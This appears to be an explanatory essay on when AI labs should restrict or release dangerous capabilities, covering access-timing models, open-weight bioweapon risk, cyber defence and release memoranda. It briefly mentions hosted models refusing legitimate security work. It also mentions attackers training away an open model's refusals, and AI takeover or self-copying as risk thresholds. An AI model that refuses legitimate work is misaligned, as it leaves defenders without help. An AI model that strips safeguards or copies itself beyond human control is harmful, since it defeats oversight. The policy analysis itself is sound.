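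The same conditions apply to defenders, but it also matters whether a good defence exists, how many people will work on it, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Software flaws are an easy case, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it out as an automatic update. Defence is harder in other fields. A blueprint for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours build better bunkers. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys.

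Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse was often more like the master key than the software flaw. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. That trick works because people recognise each other by voice, which no update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security. The contrast between the two fields has since become less clear, because labs in 2026 are especially worried about AI that finds software flaws. Programmers can usually fix these flaws, but the backlog from Project Glasswing shows that fixing them can take months.

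Labs often argue that someone else will soon publish the same thing anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude that argument, because every lab could use it and then all of them would publish. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This makes sense when other labs might follow a cautious example, as Connor Leahy hoped when he held back his copy of GPT-2, but less so when a rival has announced a release date and will not change it.

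### Commey's model of who gets access first

Commey, by contrast, counts rivals' releases among the ways around a restriction. In the model, a lab has finished an AI system that people can use for both protection and harm. If the lab restricts access, skilled attackers and defenders each look for a substitute, but casual misusers do not.

Each group finds substitutes at its own yearly rate, λ (lambda), so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's starting values, which are assumed rather than measured, are 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders. These give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

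The model adds up how long each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years. With ρ (rho) as the yearly discount rate, the expected total is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)). At Commey's rate of 0.35, skilled attackers get 2.09 discounted years with the capability and defenders get 1.90, out of a possible 2.86. The total always rises with λ, so restriction gives skilled attackers more time with the capability than defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster.

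It would be easy to conclude that the lab should publish whenever attackers are faster. But the comparison leaves out casual misusers. After t years of restriction, a group has a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Immediate release raises that probability to 1, so it adds e^(−λt). For Commey's starting values and one year, this gives:

| Group | Chance of having a substitute after a year of restriction | Added by immediate release |
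|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Casual misusers | Close to zero | Nearly 100 points |

Release helps casual misusers most, defenders less and skilled attackers least. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many casual misusers there are, how much harm each can do, how much protection defenders produce with their extra access, and how useful the model is to each group. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still helps the attackers slightly more because the model is five times as useful to them.

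If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding another one doesn't hinder that state and leaves defenders without a tool. Even then, release is better only if the benefit to defenders outweighs the combined harm from added casual misuse and from never being able to recall the weights. If the harm from being unable to recall them is large enough, release is not the better choice, however quickly attackers can get a substitute.

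### The chance that a head start works

A lab can also give the model to chosen defenders first and publish it later. In Commey's model, the chance that they put protection in place before the public release, and before skilled attackers find a substitute, is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which the chosen defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the window never closed. The second part is the chance that at least one side finishes before it closes.

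In Commey's worked case, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ = 4), and the window lasts one year (τ = 1). Defenders have a 0.5/4.5, or 11.1%, chance of finishing before attackers, and there is a 98.9% chance that at least one side finishes within the window. Multiplying the two gives defenders an 11% chance of success. A longer window would hardly help, because attackers would still finish first about 89% of the time.

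Suppose protection takes three months on average, a substitute takes five, and the window is six months long. Then μ = 4, λ = 2.4 and τ = 0.5. The first part is 4/6.4, or 62.5%, the second is 95.9%, and the chance of success is 60%. Doubling the window to a year raises it only to 62%. If defenders instead halve the time they need, to six or seven weeks, the chance rises to 76%. A lab in this position would do better to pay for engineers who write and install fixes than to delay the public release by another six months.

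All the inputs in this second case are assumed, and the formula is much simplified. It describes one typical defender, so a 60% chance does not mean that 60% of the world's software will be safe. It ignores fixes that do not work and leaks from the chosen defenders. It also assumes that attackers are as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in the twentieth. If they instead have to wait exactly five months for a rival's open model, defenders have all five months to make their fixes, and the chance of success rises from 60% to 81%.

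### Which policy comes out best

Commey also simulated four policies, scoring each by the benefits of access minus the expected harm. The simulation covered 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the speed of each group, the amount of casual misuse and the harm from losing control of the weights. Each policy scored best for some combinations.

| Policy | Share of combinations where it was best | Share with wider ranges |
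|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once, with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Chosen defenders first, then publish with safeguards | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Keep access under the lab's control | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Publish the weights at once, with few restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. The right-hand column shows how much the ranges matter. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best only 7.7% of the time. Someone could choose ranges that favour almost any policy.

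The amount of casual misuse affected the result more than the speed of skilled attackers did. In the quarter of the combinations with the least casual misuse, controlled access was best only 2.5% of the time, compared with 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Controlled access was best 25.3% of the time when skilled attackers were slowest and 12.9% when they were fastest. In this model, then, a lab deciding whether to restrict access learns more by estimating the number of casual misusers than by estimating how quickly a foreign state will catch up.

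Open weights with safeguards did well in Commey's model, even though Commey assumed that skilled attackers remove the safeguards. Commey also assumed that the safeguards still deter some casual misusers and get in the way of some legitimate work. A real safeguard would deter fewer people if anyone could bypass it by downloading a modified copy.

### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that a real decision would need and that nobody has measured:

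1. How long skilled attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How long it takes different kinds of defenders to get one they may lawfully use, and what it costs them.
3. How long defenders take to turn access into protection that works and is in place.
4. How many people would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, and how much harm they would do.
5. How much extra protection wider access produces, and whether a capability is cheaper to turn into attacks or into defences.
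6. How often hosted models refuse legitimate security work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive records to themselves.

The published lags between open and closed models do not provide the first quantity, but labs could measure some of the others. A company that gives defenders early access can ask them when their fixes went out, and check a sample of refused requests to see how many came from people doing their jobs. The fourth quantity is the hardest to measure, since people who would misuse a model but have not yet had the chance leave no records.

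### The case for withholding

Some of those people could do irreversible harm on a very large scale. After Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated this harm in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* Greenblatt expected other companies to reach that level soon and considered what would happen if some published their models' weights.

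Greenblatt estimated about 100,000 extra deaths a year on average, with a lot of uncertainty. Most years would have none, because nearly all of the average comes from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid, which Greenblatt says killed about 30 million people. Greenblatt puts that added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A 0.1% chance would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so an average of 100,000 requires either a chance of about 0.3% or some pandemics far deadlier than Covid. At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights, compared with hosted access to the same models, are that large.

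This argument depends on delaying people with a basic technical education, not skilled attackers. A state with a weapons programme may gain little from an open model, but there are far more of these people than such states, and only one person has to succeed to cause harm that defenders with the same model could not undo in time. A hosted model can refuse to help such people and report them.

One commenter objected that real terrorists rarely choose the deadliest plan. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk, but thought that a few barely competent attempts would be enough to produce probabilities this small. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that AI developers and government testing institutes now treat such an attack as a credible concern.

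Despite the estimate, Greenblatt did not campaign against open weights at this level, and thought people mainly worried about losing control of AI should not either. Open weights let outside researchers study how models work, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and thought even a small reduction in it would probably outweigh the deaths. Greenblatt did not campaign for release either, calling it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. Another commenter doubted the benefit because safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models. Greenblatt expected open weights to become harmful overall once models could speed up AI research by perhaps half, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. Greenblatt thought the same would probably be true once models could significantly speed up research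 on new biological weapons.

The estimate compares a world with open models at this level to one without any, so it does not measure the harm one more release would add. This matters more in 2026, because an open model had already matched Muse Spark on Meta's biological questions by April. Greenblatt also thought better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level, and screening works whichever model an attacker uses.

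### The case against withholding

Critics of restriction mostly write about hacking, where defenders need the same abilities as attackers. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that a security team cannot judge how serious a flaw is without understanding how someone would exploit it. Baloo accepts that restrictions slow the spread of skills to less expert people. But attackers can choose among many tools, while defenders are short of time, staff and money and have to buy through official channels. On this view, restriction hinders a hospital's security team more than it hinders the people trying to break in.

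Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation with ordinary methods, so they have less to gain from AI than defenders. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before anyone else sees it. Attackers also have reason to avoid hosted models, where the developer may notice them, and can instead take an open model and train away its refusals. Saxe therefore wants the best hacking abilities to be widely available through monitored hosted access, and American labs to publish more model weights.

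Outnumbering attackers helps defenders less than it seems, because more defenders also means more systems to protect, and an attacker needs only one that nobody has fixed. Many defenders also need staff more than they need a better model. But restricting access can make both problems worse. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes ways to favour defenders when giving out access, warns of an "offensive overhang", in which attackers obtain strong tools by theft or from another country while most defenders have never used anything similar. Schools, water companies and clinics are especially exposed because they attract attackers and can barely afford basic security.

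Early-access programmes may not reach such organisations. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that Glasswing's launch partners included 12 major technology firms, while operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved. A water company still benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, but that doesn't help with flaws in an old pump controller that no partner makes. Lawfare similarly complains that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into protection where organisations need it most.

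The arguments for and against withholding mostly concern different harms, so they conflict less than they seem to. For hacking, a defence usually exists, many people can work on it, and skilled attackers will soon have a substitute for a withheld model. A lab therefore has good reason to get the ability to defenders quickly, which it can do through hosted access without giving everyone the weights. For biological weapons, defences are slow and one casual misuser could cause a disaster, so the case for withholding is much stronger. A general-purpose model may have both abilities, and publishing its weights releases both.

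### Sharing what protects and delaying what harms

Differential technology development offers an alternative to sharing everything or sharing nothing. Nick Bostrom first proposed it, with advanced AI in mind. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes it as influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that those that reduce a risk come before those that increase it. A lab that already has both protective and dangerous work can apply the same idea to publication through selective upstreaming, by deciding which to share first.

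Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies, like the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, change the dangerous thing itself. Defensive technologies, like seat belts, reduce the damage it does without changing it. Substitutes, like solar power in place of coal, do the same job with less danger. Developers got the order right with post-quantum encryption, for example, by starting to introduce it before anyone had built a large quantum computer.

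Sandberg doubts that societies can block a technology forever, particularly if people can develop it cheaply and in secret, and counts the 1990s encryption controls among the failures. Speeding up a defence has an advantage over blocking a threat, because only one lab or funder needs to pay for the defence, whereas a dangerous method stays secret only if every lab that has it stays silent. The unilateralist's curse then works in society's favour, since a few people who wrongly dismiss the defence cannot stop others from pursuing it.

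The approach relies on people predicting which technologies will protect and which will harm, and they sometimes get this badly wrong. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg expects the approach to work best for a simple technology with a direct effect on one problem, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict.

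### A better coding agent

A coding agent, a model that writes, runs and repairs programs with little supervision, is a hard case for sharing some advances and withholding others because it is as general-purpose as software itself. If a lab trains an agent that completes twice as many difficult tasks as the previous version, it will help volunteers repair their programs and criminals break into them.

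The lab cannot easily release the agent's ability to fix security flaws while withholding its ability to exploit them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, say that Anthropic did not specifically train the model to find and exploit flaws. Those skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made it better at fixing flaws. The agent could also help other companies build stronger AI. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes restricting AI that can do AI research, which it considers the most worrying kind, while encouraging AI for forecasting or policy advice. But it concedes that outsiders might train a permitted model into a forbidden one.

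Earlier security tools also helped both sides. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defending open software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders eventually, but perhaps attackers in the short term if labs release the models carelessly. Anthropic sells such models, so the forecast calls for some caution. The comparison with fuzzers may also be too hopeful, because a fuzzer only finds the crash and a person still has to write the attack. Labs also should not apply the comparison to biology, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

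The lab cannot split the agent's abilities, but it can keep the agent and share its results. It can run the agent on widely used programs and give away the repairs, which protect everyone who installs them. Attackers can study the repairs, but they don't get the agent. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests a similar arrangement for the most dangerous systems, in which a government or developer keeps the model and uses it to carry out test attacks for organisations that ask. A water company would then learn where it is weak without needing the staff to run the model or the security to protect it.

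The lab can also vary who gets access and how much. For medium-risk systems, *Asymmetry by Design* proposes nearly full access for makers of operating systems and security products, partial access for vetted researchers and smaller suppliers, and access with ordinary safeguards for everyone else. This gives the strongest tools to the organisations that can protect the most people, though it may widen the gap between large and small organisations. It also relies on recipients to keep their access secure, and CSIS's *Who Pays?* mentions reports that people had used Mythos without authorisation despite tight restrictions.

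For the coding agent, the most sensible order is probably to publish the repairs first, offer monitored hosted access next, and release the weights last, if at all. If an equally good open agent already exists, the lab might reasonably release the weights without waiting, because withholding them would deny attackers almost nothing and leave small projects with a worse tool.

### What to record before deciding

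Commey recommends that a lab write a release memorandum stating the period the decision covers, the groups it affects, each group's estimated chance of access with and without release, the evidence, and what would reopen the question. The lab should add to Commey's list the date it first had the ability, which outsiders rarely know. The entries below are invented examples for the coding agent.

| What to record | Example |
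|---|---|
| Withheld part, and when the lab first had it | Model weights, 1 March |
| Period the decision covers | 12 months |
| Skilled attackers' chance of a substitute in that time | 90%, most likely from a rival's open model |
| Small defenders' chance | 60%, because many could not run such a model |
| Casual misusers' chance | 10%; no good estimate of how many there are |
| Protection the delay should produce | Repairs installed in 200 named programs by 1 September |
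| Reasons to reconsider | A rival publishes weights, running costs halve, or the repairs are late |

Most of these numbers will be guesses, but the lab can check a dated guess against what happens and learn from its errors, which it can't do with a general claim that the delay "gives defenders time". The lab should keep the entry for casual misusers even when it has no good estimate, because the decision may depend on that entry.

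The lab should also track when each group became able to use a model. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing it, but recommended running it on at least 64 AI chips, so a national laboratory could use it that week while a small hospital still could not. Commey suggests recording four dates for every model: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the release of the weights, and the date each group had it working.

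Such records would be more useful if labs used the same headings. Özcan and colleagues point out that labs have no common standard for these decisions, and one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. With comparable records, an outside reviewer could see whether two labs disagreed about the attackers, the defenders or only the acceptable level of risk.

The lab should also state in the memorandum what it expects to earn from each option. Restricted access brings in subscriptions whether or not it protects anyone, and open weights can hurt a competitor while other people are harmed by misuse. If the 200 programs are still unrepaired in September and the lab extends the restriction anyway, a reviewer can compare the lost protection with the money the lab made in the meantime.
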